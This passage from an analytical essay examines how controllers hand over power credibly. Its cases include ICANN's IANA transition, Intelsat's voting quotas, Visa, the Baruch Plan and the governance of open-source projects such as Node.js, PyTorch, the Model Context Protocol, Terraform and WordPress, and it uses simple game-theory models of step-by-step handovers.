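
Keeping the contract had become a diplomatic problem for the United States. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 countries backed a resolution to expand the authority of the International Telecommunication Union. The following year, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the scale of American surveillance. ICANN had no part in the surveillance, but the disclosures increased mistrust of any American role in running the internet. In October 2013, the technical organisations that coordinate the internet called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions. NTIA argued that its clerical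 role had come to irritate other governments and gave some of them a reason to demand a United Nations takeover.

The plan seems to have helped. Strickling reported in 2016 that nearly 30 of the 89 countries had since joined a consensus to send the plan forward, but he was defending his own policy and gave some of the credit to American diplomacy.

The government lost little directly by giving up the role. It paid nothing for the contract, and it had never used its right of approval to block anything. In the previous section's model, V, the yearly value of control, was small, while breaking the promise would have damaged American credibility with other countries. Yet keeping the promise still took sixteen years longer than planned. The case is therefore more useful as a guide to building a replacement than as evidence that a controller will give up something it values highly.

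A political deadline helped too. Digital Watch's *A post IANA transition ICANN* (2016) reports a discussion among people who had worked on the transition. Steven DelBianco of the trade association NetChoice said the end of the Obama administration helped the transition succeed. The drafters could not count on the next president to let the contract lapse. Farzaneh Badii, then at the University of Hamburg, said the time pressure was a drawback.

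### Opposition in Congress and in court

Critics in Congress feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence over the internet once the United States gave up its role. Others accepted the plan but wanted to delay it, arguing that the government could not reverse it and should first see the new controls working. In June 2015, the House of Representatives voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress 30 legislative days to review the plan before the contract could end, but the bill never became law.

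Congress forbade NTIA to spend money on relinquishing its role during the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years. The second ban lapsed under its own terms on 1 October 2016, the day the contract expired. A House committee had voted to renew it, but the renewal had not become law by then. TechFreedom, a think tank, argued that NTIA had already broken the ban in August by announcing that it would let the contract expire, as CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016) reported.

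Opponents also argued that the root zone file was government property, which under the Constitution only Congress may give away. The Benton Institute's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* summarises a Government Accountability Office legal opinion that the file was unlikely to be government property. Just before the handover, the attorneys general of four states sued to stop it, claiming among other things that it put free speech at risk. Domain Incite (2016) reported that a federal judge in Texas refused to block the handover, hours before the contract ran out.

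The handover was harder to stop because NTIA only had to let a contract expire. Opponents of the handover needed a new law or a court order to block it, and they ran out of time to get either. If it had required an act of Congress, as a bill from Senator Ted Cruz proposed, they would only have had to prevent a vote.

### What the United States kept

The US government kept some power. Only the part of NTIA's agreement with Verisign about approving changes to the root zone file ended in October 2016, and the Commerce Department kept control over the maximum price Verisign may charge for .com names. The United States also sits on ICANN's governmental committee. The board must give the committee's advice special consideration only if no government has formally opposed it, so any government, including the American one, can deny the advice that status. ICANN also agreed not to reassign .gov or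 .mil, the domains of the US government and military, without the US government's written approval.

ICANN also remains under California law. Its bylaws keep its main office in Los Angeles County, and moving its legal home would require changes that the Empowered Community can reject. The community wanted this because its powers depend on California law and on courts that will enforce it. But it also leaves ICANN subject to American sanctions and competition law, and to California's attorney general, who supervises charities. NTIA cannot revive the old contract unless ICANN agrees, but Congress could still pass laws that bind ICANN as a company based in Los Angeles.

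### The attempted sale of .org

In November 2019, the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Many charities use .org addresses, and some feared that a profit-seeking owner would raise prices or give in to pressure to censor them. The sale needed ICANN's consent. California's attorney general opposed it, and in April 2020 ICANN's board refused to approve it.

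Drazek and colleagues count this as a success for the new system. They point out that one of the stress tests had anticipated such legal action, and they argue that the prospect of a community challenge "cast a long shadow" over the board's deliberations. The evidence that it influenced the board is weak. None of the five members began a petition. The attorney general could act alone, while a community challenge would have needed three members to agree. Drazek and colleagues also helped negotiate the system they were judging, and Drazek works for Verisign, which has contracts with ICANN.

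The board may have weighed both threats, but only the attorney general had already begun to act. The outcome pleased many .org users, yet it came from an official whom the Empowered Community neither appoints nor controls. Drazek and colleagues acknowledge a concern that interested parties may now lobby the attorney general's office for results they could not get through ICANN's own process.

### The community's powers after ten years

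The Empowered Community has routinely used its power to approve changes to fundamental bylaws. It held its first public forum in June 2017, on a plan to move the handling of complaints against ICANN's decisions to a new board committee, according to Digital Watch's *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017). At another forum in June 2026, nobody spoke against proposed changes to the oversight of the naming service. The board's chair, Tripti Sinha, said it was the third such forum she had attended, according to the transcript published by ICANN (2026).

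Attempts to overrule the board have been less successful. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents ordinary internet users, tried in 2025 and 2026. Both disputes concerned the regular reviews that the drafters had moved into the bylaws so that ICANN could not cancel them. ICANN had repeatedly postponed three of these reviews. The committee's 2025 petition called for the accountability review to resume, but the other members dismissed it. In May 2026, the board approved a bylaw change to pause the reviews while a separate group redesigned the system.

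The committee set out its objections in ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026). The last accountability review reported in May 2020, and the committee calculated that under the new bylaw the next one might not make recommendations until September 2029. It accused the board of changing the rules only after falling far behind on its obligations. The petition needed support from one other member within about a week but got none, and Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the process on 9 June.

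The failure could mean that the other members agreed with the board or that they had too little time to organise. The minutes of the GNSO Council (2026), which decides for the generic names organisation, point mostly to agreement. Registries had generally supported the pause, and internet service providers worried that the petition would undermine a half-finished redesign. But the registrars' representative said his group had not had time to form an official position, and the council's chair complained that the council had only seven days to respond. Some councillors sympathised with parts of the petition but declined to join it.

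If most members wanted the pause, the system worked as its designers intended. But the reviews were already years overdue when the board asked to change the rule. The community's powers are strongest when the board needs approval, because the board cannot act until it gets enough votes. When the board fails to do something, its critics have to gather the votes, and the board gets its way if they cannot.

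Winning a case against ICANN may not be enough either. Applicants for new domains have won accountability rulings against ICANN without obtaining the domain they applied for, according to *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, an opinion piece on CircleID.

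## Voting shares fixed by rule and the question of who moves first

The US government's contract with ICANN ended on a single day, but a controller can also hand over power in stages, with the recipients giving money or concessions in return at each stage. Each side then risks less at a time. Suppose two rivals agree to give each other ten assets, each worth 1 to the giver and 2 to the recipient. If one rival delivers all ten first and gets nothing back, it loses 10. If they exchange one asset at a time, it can stop after losing 1.

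The last exchange is the weak point, because whoever delivers last will get nothing more in return. The other side can foresee this and hold back its own final asset, which removes the reason for the delivery before that, and so on back to the start. An uneven schedule makes the problem worse. If the first nine assets are worth 1 each to their owner and the tenth is worth 50, nine punctual deliveries are weak evidence that the owner will hand over the tenth.

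Voting shares can hide an abrupt transfer of control. Under simple majority rule, a founder who goes from 90% of the votes to 51% over several years can still win every vote alone, but loses that power on dropping to 49%. Recipients who watch only the percentages may think the handover is nearly complete while the founder still decides every vote.

### Steps that nobody can take back

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who decide each year how far to cooperate and can never reduce their cooperation. Disarmament is one of its examples, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild. A cheated player cannot take back what it has given and can only refuse to give more. Each step therefore depends on the prospect of another. Lockwood and Thomas trace this point to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960.

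In one example, cooperating at level c lowers a player's own payoff by c²/2 a year and raises the other player's by c. The best level for both is 1, which leaves each with 0.5 a year. Suppose d, the weight on next year's gains, is 0.8. If both planned to go straight to 1, either could stay at 0 while the other went to 1 and gain 1 a year for ever, so neither would trust the plan.

The best schedule that both would keep to starts at 0.4 and continues to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59. It reaches only 0.69 after ten rounds and slowly approaches 0.8 without reaching it. A player who cheats at the first step collects 0.4 a year for ever, which is worth 2 in total. Keeping to the schedule is also worth exactly 2, so a bigger first step would make cheating the better choice.

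The players stop short of 1 because further steps near the top bring almost no joint gain but still reduce the payoff of the player who takes them. More patient players get further. If losses and gains are proportional to the amount given, patient players can approach full cooperation. When each unit reduces the giver's payoff by k and raises the other player's by b, they reach a fraction 1 − (k/(d·b))ᵗ of the full level after t rounds. With k = 0.5, b = 1 and d = 0.9, that is 44% after one round and 95% after five. If d is no greater than k/b, nobody takes the first step.

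Lockwood and Thomas also find that making steps slightly reversible can help, because a player can then retaliate by taking something back. Irreversible steps can therefore hurt the recipients too, who may be unable to recover what they gave in return.

Early steps can make later ones easier by changing what each side stands to lose. Chisik (1998) models trade agreements in which firms specialise and invest in serving a partner country. Those sunk costs raise the penalty for breaking the agreement, so tariff cuts start small and deepen over time. A controller might likewise find it harder to renege once its own business depends on the recipients.

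Lockwood and Thomas model identical players who give each other the same thing. A controller and its recipients are rarely identical, and the controller often holds one asset that it can't divide. Votes are easier to divide than most assets, and Intelsat's founders wrote rules for dividing them.

### Intelsat's opening terms

In 1962, the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company meant to build a global satellite network with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries opened for signature the interim agreements that founded Intelsat, the international organisation that would own the satellites.

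The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave each member a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat, which represented the United States, had 61%, Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Comsat also managed the system from day to day, so it had effective control.

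When new members joined, every existing member's quota automatically shrank in proportion. A newcomer with 5% would have cut Comsat's share from 61% to about 58% and Britain's from 8.4% to about 8%. But the agreement capped newcomers' combined original quotas at 17%, so Comsat could never fall below 83% of its opening share, which left it a narrow majority of about 50.6% of the votes.

Comsat still could not settle the most important matters alone. On fourteen subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a proposal needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. With Comsat at 61, that meant 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 between them, so they could not pass any of these proposals without Comsat.

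For some decisions about the first satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 votes if members had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. The Europeans, with 30.5% of the votes, could delay such a decision for two months but could not stop it if those three sided with Comsat. Winning enough votes became a little harder for Comsat as new members joined, because existing members' quotas shrank while the required margin stayed the same.

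### Why the others accepted a promise

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970. The new agreement, whatever its form, had to give every member a chance to help determine general policy.

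But the interim terms would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them, so Comsat could have kept its majority by letting the talks fail. Under the IANA contract, by contrast, NTIA had to act if it wanted to keep its role past the expiry date.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar body for advanced AI, explains why both sides still made the deal. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could bargain from a stronger position later. Washington wanted a quick success in the space race and control over the first technical choices, and its negotiators expected to make promises about the permanent agreement in return.

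In Powell's example, bargaining failed because the controller was growing stronger. Here the controller expected to grow weaker, so its promise needed to hold only until the recipients could press for better terms themselves.

### Twenty-seven months of talks

American officials were planning their concessions before the conference opened. In an internal paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, Doyle and Miller (1968) concluded that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable" because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. But they advised against giving it up for nothing. The United States might trade it for something such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain the manager for a period of years.

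They also distinguished between a formal veto and the ability to block a decision. They thought a rule that prevented any two members from vetoing a proposal would do little harm, because the United States could almost always find two or more allies on an important matter. They were equally unworried about an assembly of all the members, and thought Washington should give it whatever would "enhance its prestige and sense of reality," provided that the smaller governing body still made the real decisions.

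The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation, describes the talks in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). The first American chairman had thought a single meeting would be enough, but the talks took 27 months, during which Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79. A compromise from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970. The final agreement came into force in February 1973, three years after the target date.

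JAXA's *Space Law*, a collection of legal texts from Japan's space agency, includes the new voting rules for Intelsat's board. Each governor's votes were proportional to how much the members he represented used the satellites, mainly for international calls and other public services. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If one governor was entitled to 52% and there were twenty others, each of the others would gain 0.6 of a percentage point. That would raise a governor with 1.5% to 2.1%, but one with 10% only to 10.6%.

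A major decision could pass with either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first route alone, since the others had only 60%. To block the second, it needed three other governors to join it. Doyle and Miller had foreseen a rule much like this and expected their country to be comfortable with it.

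Comsat's management ended in stages. Comsat ran the satellites under contract for six more years while Intelsat's own staff took over finance and some administration. Responsibility for the rest passed to Intelsat in 1979, although the agreement required the new managers to contract out as much technical work as was practical. Washburn said the other delegations had wanted a faster change. The six years gave Comsat time to adjust and the new staff time to learn how to run the system before they had to do it alone.

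### How much control Washington lost

Tying votes to use mattered more than the 40% cap. As other countries built ground stations and sent more traffic, the American share fell without any further negotiation. By the mid-1980s, Intelsat had 109 members and Comsat's share was 23%, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. With that share, the United States could no longer block a two-thirds vote by itself.

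The rule had this effect only because use spread to other countries. If American traffic had grown faster than everyone else's, the rule would have protected the United States, and only the cap would have limited its vote. Recipients who accept a formula because they expect their use to grow can therefore end up in a weak position if it does not.

Washburn attributed Comsat's cooperation to "forward-looking management" that saw change as inevitable. He was praising colleagues and defending his own agreement, but the internal paper from 1968 supports his claim that management saw change as inevitable. The United States also needed other governments to build or allow ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies. *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System under the INTELSAT Agreements* (Hadar, 1991) lists political benefits that Washington expected from foreign participation,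 such as calming suspicions of an American monopoly and discouraging rival systems. Forcing its partners to keep the interim terms would have put those benefits at risk.

By 1971, Washington had also obtained much of what it wanted from early control. Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, so it could serve poorer countries as well as the busy Atlantic routes. It achieved global coverage in 1969. V in the earlier model had fallen because the most valuable decisions had already been made. Competition is another possible explanation. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order*, which includes Intelsat among its cases, argues that institutions with more competitors are more willing to change. But Intelsat had no serious rival during the talks, so any pressure came mostly from the prospect of one.

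The United States kept effective control over access to space, which the votes did not cover. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, and France and Germany launched their Symphonie satellite on an American rocket in 1974. The United States had first insisted on a single global system but conceded that members could set up regional ones. A member planning a regional system had to submit its plans to Intelsat, which would judge whether the system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm. The judgment was only advisory, and the agreement set no penalty for ignoring it.

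That concession later allowed the United States to bypass Intelsat. In November 1984, President Reagan decided that the national interest required private satellite systems separate from Intelsat, and the American regulator approved several the next year. Washburn told Seavey that if the United States went ahead against Intelsat's advice, it would be "thumbing its nose at all the other countries." The United States held less than a quarter of the votes by then, but it could license a competitor without a vote.

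Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and the satellite operator SES completed its purchase of Intelsat in 2025. A small treaty organisation, ITSO (2025), still oversees the guarantee of non-discriminatory access to the satellites. Comsat's handover therefore succeeded on its own terms, but the recipients gained control of an organisation that was about to become less important.

### Why Bank of America gave up its card

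Bank of America launched the BankAmericard, the credit card now called Visa, in California in 1958, and began licensing it to banks in other states in 1966. The licensees disliked depending on a potential competitor that owned the brand and set the rules. They also complained about rising fraud and the difficulty of settling payments when a customer of one bank used the card at a shop served by another.

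In 1968, a group of licensees began to study these problems under Dee Hock, a manager at a bank in Seattle. They concluded that the member banks should own the system jointly. In 1970, Bank of America agreed and transferred the American programme to a new company, National BankAmericard Inc., whose members were the banks that issued the card. A similar body took over the international programme in 1974, and a few years later the name Visa replaced the founder's.

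Bank of America gave up ownership of the network but kept its own cardholders and the income from lending to them. Its customers could use their cards in more places as other banks joined, and the members shared the cost of building electronic systems to approve and settle payments. A network that one bank owned might never have grown as large, especially since unhappy licensees could leave for the jointly owned network that competing banks had formed in 1966, which became Mastercard.

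In the earlier section's model, control is worth the same whether or not the controller shares it. Visa suggests that sharing can raise its value. Suppose the network is worth V a year under one owner and W a year under joint ownership, of which the founder keeps a fraction s. The founder gains by sharing whenever sW is greater than V. If it keeps a fifth, the network must be worth more than five times as much under joint ownership as under one owner. If the other banks would leave after a breach, the founder also has a reason to keep its word, because taking back control would reduce the network's value to V.

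This is an unusual case, and the most favourable kind for a handover, because the other banks brought customers and shops that Bank of America could not have reached alone. A controller that can expand without help lacks this reason to share. Much of the inside account also comes from Hock, who became the new company's chief executive and had an interest in presenting the change as a triumph of persuasion.

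### Controls or disarmament first

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about ten. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan based on this proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch presented it on 14 June.

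Under the Baruch Plan, countries would first accept the authority, its inspections and a system of punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would negotiate the details of inspection and enforcement separately, and the veto would remain.

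The American plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and laboratories and accept limits on its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. Surveys of uranium deposits could also have revealed targets to American military planners. The United States had no fixed date by which it had to disarm, and it would have had a large say in whether the controls were good enough. If it decided they were not, the Soviet Union could not have taken back the information it had revealed. Moscow also expected America's allies to have a majority in the authority, and without a veto it could not have stopped them from voting to punish it.

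Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have given up its only bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Those bombs also helped offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. If inspectors later found a violation, or never got in, a Soviet veto could block any collective response. The United States could have built new bombs, since its scientists still knew how, but that would have taken time.

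The exchange was unequal from the Soviet side because, even after perfect disarmament, the United States would still have known how to make a bomb and the Soviet Union would not. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee had suggested releasing information in stages, which would have narrowed the gap slowly. But it is hard to divide a transfer into small steps when even a few bombs matter so much and one side cannot forget what it knows. The two governments never agreed on a schedule in which each concession was small enough to risk.

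On 30 December 1946, the commission voted ten to none to endorse a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the talks continued without agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better order of steps could have saved the plan. Barton Bernstein stressed that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. On that view, mutual distrust caused the failure, and a more patient exchange of concessions might have been worth trying. David Holloway, who studied the Soviet bomb project, concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered.

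Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, which supports Holloway. That does not prove that Stalin would have refused every bargain, and the United States never offered to begin with a large concession. But a better order of steps can help only if both sides prefer the final result to what they could get alone, and it is doubtful that Stalin did.

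## The right to leave with a copy in open-source projects

The owner of an open-source project takes an irreversible step on the first day, by publishing the code under a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. In the atomic talks of 1946, each government wanted the other to take such a step first. People who later fall out with the owner can fork the project, which means copying it and developing it separately under new leadership. Unlike critics of ICANN's board, who have to find allies within days, a programmer can copy a project alone in a few minutes, though it is much harder to persuade other people to use the copy.

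### What the licence gives away

The controller of an open-source project usually holds five things:

- the copyright in the code, which lets it choose the licence;
- the trademark, meaning the project's name and logo;
- the right to approve changes to the official version;
- the servers from which people download the software, its updates and its add-ons;
- the paid staff who know the code best.

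An open licence gives everyone lasting rights to the code but to nothing else. Anyone who has a published version can keep using and changing it, as long as they follow the licence. The controller can still stop them from using the project's name, reject their changes, shut them out of its servers and move its staff to other work.

The controller may also be able to release later versions under stricter terms. It generally needs to own the copyright in all the code or have every owner's permission, so many companies ask outside contributors to sign an agreement granting that permission in advance. Linux has thousands of copyright owners and a licence that requires altered versions to stay open when people distribute them, so in practice nobody could close it. Someone deciding whether to trust a company's open-source promise should therefore read the contributor agreement as well as the licence.

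### What a fork costs

Suppose a controller starts to exploit its position, for instance by favouring its own products, and this costs the project's users x a year in total. A fork would cost them F once, to choose a new name, move their systems and set up servers, and then r a year to pay developers. With d again the weight on next year's costs, leaving pays when

x > r + (1 − d)F

Suppose a fork would cost users $20 million once (F) plus $3 million a year (r), and they value each year's costs at 0.9 times the previous year's (d). The controller can then impose costs of up to $5 million a year before users would be better off leaving, so the possibility of a fork limits abuse but doesn't end it. The limit is higher if the controller employs most of the developers. If users would have to spend $30 million a year on replacements, the controller can impose costs of up to $32 million a year.

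The formula treats users as one group, but in practice they have to coordinate their move to the fork. A fork that attracts a tenth of them needs nearly as many developers as one that attracts them all, and people who write add-ons may not support the smaller fork. Each user may wait for the others to move first, as citizens do in Weingast's account of resistance. A few large companies can solve this problem by committing staff to the fork at the start.

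A successful fork punishes the controller by taking away its users, so the loss grows with the value of control, as it does when a council deposes a ruler. But the controller keeps the name and everyone who stays. (Blockchain projects can fork too, and the section on split keys returns to them.)

### Node.js and the fork that came back

Node.js runs JavaScript programs on servers. Joyent, a cloud computing company, owned its trademark and managed the project. By 2014, many contributors were unhappy with slow releases and Joyent's control over decisions. Some of them formed a group called Node Forward and made a copy whose changes they hoped to merge into Joyent's version. They said they would rather bring Joyent into a neutral foundation but were ready to release a fork if they had to. They announced a fork called io.js that December and released its first version in January 2015.

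InfoQ (2015) reported that io.js development soon became busier than Node.js development had ever been, and that Uber, MongoDB and Microsoft's cloud service began to support io.js. Some users were unhappy, and one feared that every extra fork would multiply the work and slow everyone down. In February, Joyent announced that it would create a foundation with backing from IBM, PayPal and Microsoft. The io.js technical committee voted on 13 May to join it (Wolfgang, 2015, *io.js voted to join the Node.js Foundation*). The Next Web's *Node.js and io.js are settling their differences, merging back together* (2015) reported the merger on 16 June, and the first combined version came out in September.

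The Node.js Foundation separated control of its money from control of the code. The Linux Foundation's *Node.js Foundation Advances Community Collaboration, Announces New Members and Ratified Technical Governance* describes a Technical Steering Committee that directs technical decisions. Node.js's list of the first board members shows that most came from companies such as IBM, Intel and Microsoft. The chair of the technical committee also had a seat.

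Joyent proposed the foundation only a month after the first release of io.js, which suggests that the fork at least hastened the proposal. Joyent might have given up some control anyway, since it had set up an advisory board in October 2014. The fork was unusually easy because the people who left had been doing much of the work and did not need to hire others to do it.

### Python's choice of a council

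Guido van Rossum created the programming language Python and had the final say on changes to it, with the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life." In July 2018, after a bitter argument over new syntax he had approved, he gave up the role. He named no successor and let the core developers, who have permission to change the code, decide how to govern themselves.

Python's core developers wrote several competing governance designs, one of which kept a single leader. *The External Council Governance Model* (Dower, 2018) proposed a council that would exclude core developers, so that the people making the final decisions would not be judging their own work. *PEP 8015* proposed a committee of five core developers, no more than two of them from the same employer. In December 2018, the core developers voted for a different plan, an elected steering council of five with the same employer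 limit. They elect a new council after each major release, and van Rossum won a seat on the first one.

Python's rules limit any one company's employees to two of the five seats. If three of the top five candidates in an election work for the same company, whichever of them got the fewest votes drops out and the sixth candidate moves up. If a member's job change breaks the limit during the term, someone has to resign. The reason given in the winning proposal was that even the appearance of one company dominating Python could erode trust. The limit stops any one company from gaining a majority by hiring members or candidates, though two companies could still hold four of the five seats between them.

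Python is weak evidence about reluctant controllers because van Rossum wanted to leave. A nonprofit, the Python Software Foundation, already held the trademark, so he had little to hand over except the developers' habit of deferring to him. The developers took five months to choose a replacement, but this delay was less risky than it would be in most organisations because existing versions of Python kept working.

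### PyTorch's votes and its developers

Engineers at Meta built PyTorch, which became the most popular software for creating and training neural networks. In September 2022, Meta moved it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) lists AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as the companies on the first board.

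The Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2022) set out in advance how Meta's voting power would fall. For the first year, Meta would have 1.2 times as many votes as all the other members' representatives together. For the year starting on the second anniversary it would have 0.8 times as many, and from the third anniversary every representative would have one vote. With five other companies on the board, Meta would start with 6 votes out of 11, enough to win alone, then drop to 4 out of 9, when it would need one ally, and end with 1 out of 6.

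These steps required no new agreement, unlike the end of Comsat's majority in Intelsat. Changing the charter took two-thirds of the votes and the Linux Foundation's approval, so Meta, with 6 of 11 votes, could not have extended its advantage alone. But the charter was carelessly drafted and set no special share for the year between the first and second anniversaries. Under a literal reading, Meta's votes fell to one in September 2023 and jumped back to 44% a year later. The Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2025), an amended version, repeated this wording. A recipient with less goodwill towards Meta might have disputed it.

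Since the third anniversary, Meta has had no special voting rights. Under the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which includes the charter as amended in January 2026, each representative has one vote. A Platinum member pays $350,000 a year and appoints its own representative. Gold members pay $150,000 a year and share one representative for every three companies. The Linux Foundation or its affiliate holds the trademarks.

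But these votes give the board little power over the code. The charter bars the board from technical management, including setting the rules on who may approve changes. The board's one strong power over technical leadership is to remove the lead maintainer, which takes a four-fifths vote. PyTorch (2022) announced at the time of the move that individual maintainers would keep control of technical decisions. Many of those maintainers worked for Meta.

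Yue and Nagle's *Igniting Innovation* (2025) found that Meta's employees made about 71% of all changes to the code from the project's public release until 2024. As of July 2024, nearly two years after the handover, only Meta's employees could complete the last step of adding a change to the official version, because Meta ran its own products on the same code. Meta had therefore given up formal control of the foundation on schedule but kept much of its effective control of the software.

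PyTorch's dependence on Meta may have changed since then. Soumith Chintala, PyTorch's long-time leader, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta and the project. PyTorch's list of maintainers, last updated in April 2026, still named him as lead. The list omits maintainers' employers, so outsiders cannot use it to check how much the project still depends on Meta.

Other companies nevertheless behaved as if Meta's handover of PyTorch mattered. Yue and Nagle tracked 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and found that participation by outside companies rose by about 25% after the handover. The increase came from chip makers, which have to write code to make PyTorch work on their own chips. Before the handover, Meta could have made that work worthless by dropping support for a chip. Companies that only used PyTorch to build applications faced less of this risk, and their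 participation did not change.

Meta's own participation fell, so the total number of contributors rose only slightly. A controller that expects less influence over a project may also invest less in it, and recipients who depend on its staff should plan for that. The result is fairly persuasive because Yue and Nagle also compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar project under Google. But Meta had approached some companies months before the announcement, which makes the timing less clear, and the paper discloses that the Linux Foundation helps fund Nagle's research group. Meta's motives are harder to establish. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study that includes PyTorch as a case, warns that press releases about such donations often obscure the commercial incentives behind them.

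### Anthropic's gift of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in 2024 and gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but each project keeps control of its own technical direction. In the announcement, the MCP project told its users, "For MCP little changes" (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

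Under the Model Context Protocol's rules as of early December 2026, its two lead maintainers hold the most power. They can veto any decision, appoint and remove the six core maintainers, and administer all the project's servers. Only the leads can propose a change to the governance rules, and the change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, an affiliate of the Linux Foundation. If one lead steps down, the other chooses the replacement, under a procedure set out in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025).

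One of MCP's two leads, David Soria Parra, helped invent it at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, also worked at Anthropic when he took the post in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services became a core maintainer at the same time. Posts belong to people rather than companies, so a lead who left Anthropic for a rival could keep the post. But MCP has no limit like Python's on members from one employer, and leads who wanted to rewrite the rules could first dismiss the core maintainers who objected, in which case LF Projects would be the only outside check.

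Anthropic gave up the ability to close later versions of the project, because the project must use an open licence and contributors keep the copyright in their new work. But the board of the Agentic AI Foundation, where other companies have seats, cannot overrule the project's leads on technical matters. The foundation guarantees board seats to eight Platinum members, who pay $350,000 each, and all eight places are taken. It had 305 members by October 2026, so most members have no guaranteed seat (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

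The other companies' best protection is probably their own size. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have built MCP into their products and could afford to maintain a rival version. They would be reluctant to leave, because a common format is useful only while everyone shares it, but Anthropic would also lose if they did.

### Terraform's change of licence

HashiCorp made Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers from written instructions. In August 2023, after nine years under an open licence, it announced that the licence for later versions would bar rivals from using them in competing products. It could do this because outside contributors had signed agreements that let it change the licence. Companies that had built businesses on Terraform asked HashiCorp to reverse the decision, and when it did not, they forked the last open version. The fork, called OpenTofu, joined the Linux Foundation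 that September and had its first stable release in January 2024.

HashiCorp also changed the terms of its registry, the server that lists Terraform's add-ons, so that people could use downloads from it only with HashiCorp's own product. The OpenTofu team had to build another registry, which it could afford to do because several companies had pledged to pay full-time developers.

The fork gave Terraform's users an alternative, but it did not make HashiCorp restore the open licence. Eight months after the licence change, IBM agreed to buy the company for $6.4 billion. If V in the earlier model is high enough, a controller may accept losing some users to keep more of the income from the rest.

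The company that owns Redis, a widely used database, tightened its licence in March 2024, and within days Amazon, Google and others were backing a fork called Valkey. In May 2025 the company brought back an open licence. The fork was probably not the only reason, since the database's original author had rejoined the company and argued for the change. But losing the support of some of the largest cloud companies so quickly made the threat to the company's business harder to ignore.

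### One person's hold over WordPress

About two-fifths of websites run on WordPress, and anyone may copy its code. Matt Mullenweg co-founded the project and runs Automattic, which sells WordPress services. The nonprofit WordPress Foundation owns the trademark but gave Automattic the exclusive right to license it for commercial use. Mullenweg personally owns WordPress.org, the site from which most installations download their updates and add-ons.

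In September 2024, Mullenweg called WP Engine, a rival hosting company, a "cancer to WordPress" that profited from the project and gave little back. *Automattic vs. WP Engine* (Tsai, 2024) quotes a letter in which WP Engine's lawyers alleged that Automattic had threatened to "go to war" unless it received tens of millions of dollars. Mullenweg then cut WP Engine off from WordPress.org, so its customers could not update their add-ons in the usual way. In October he took over the WordPress.org listing of one of WP Engine's most popular add-ons. WP Engine sued, and in December a federal judge ordered him to restore its access.

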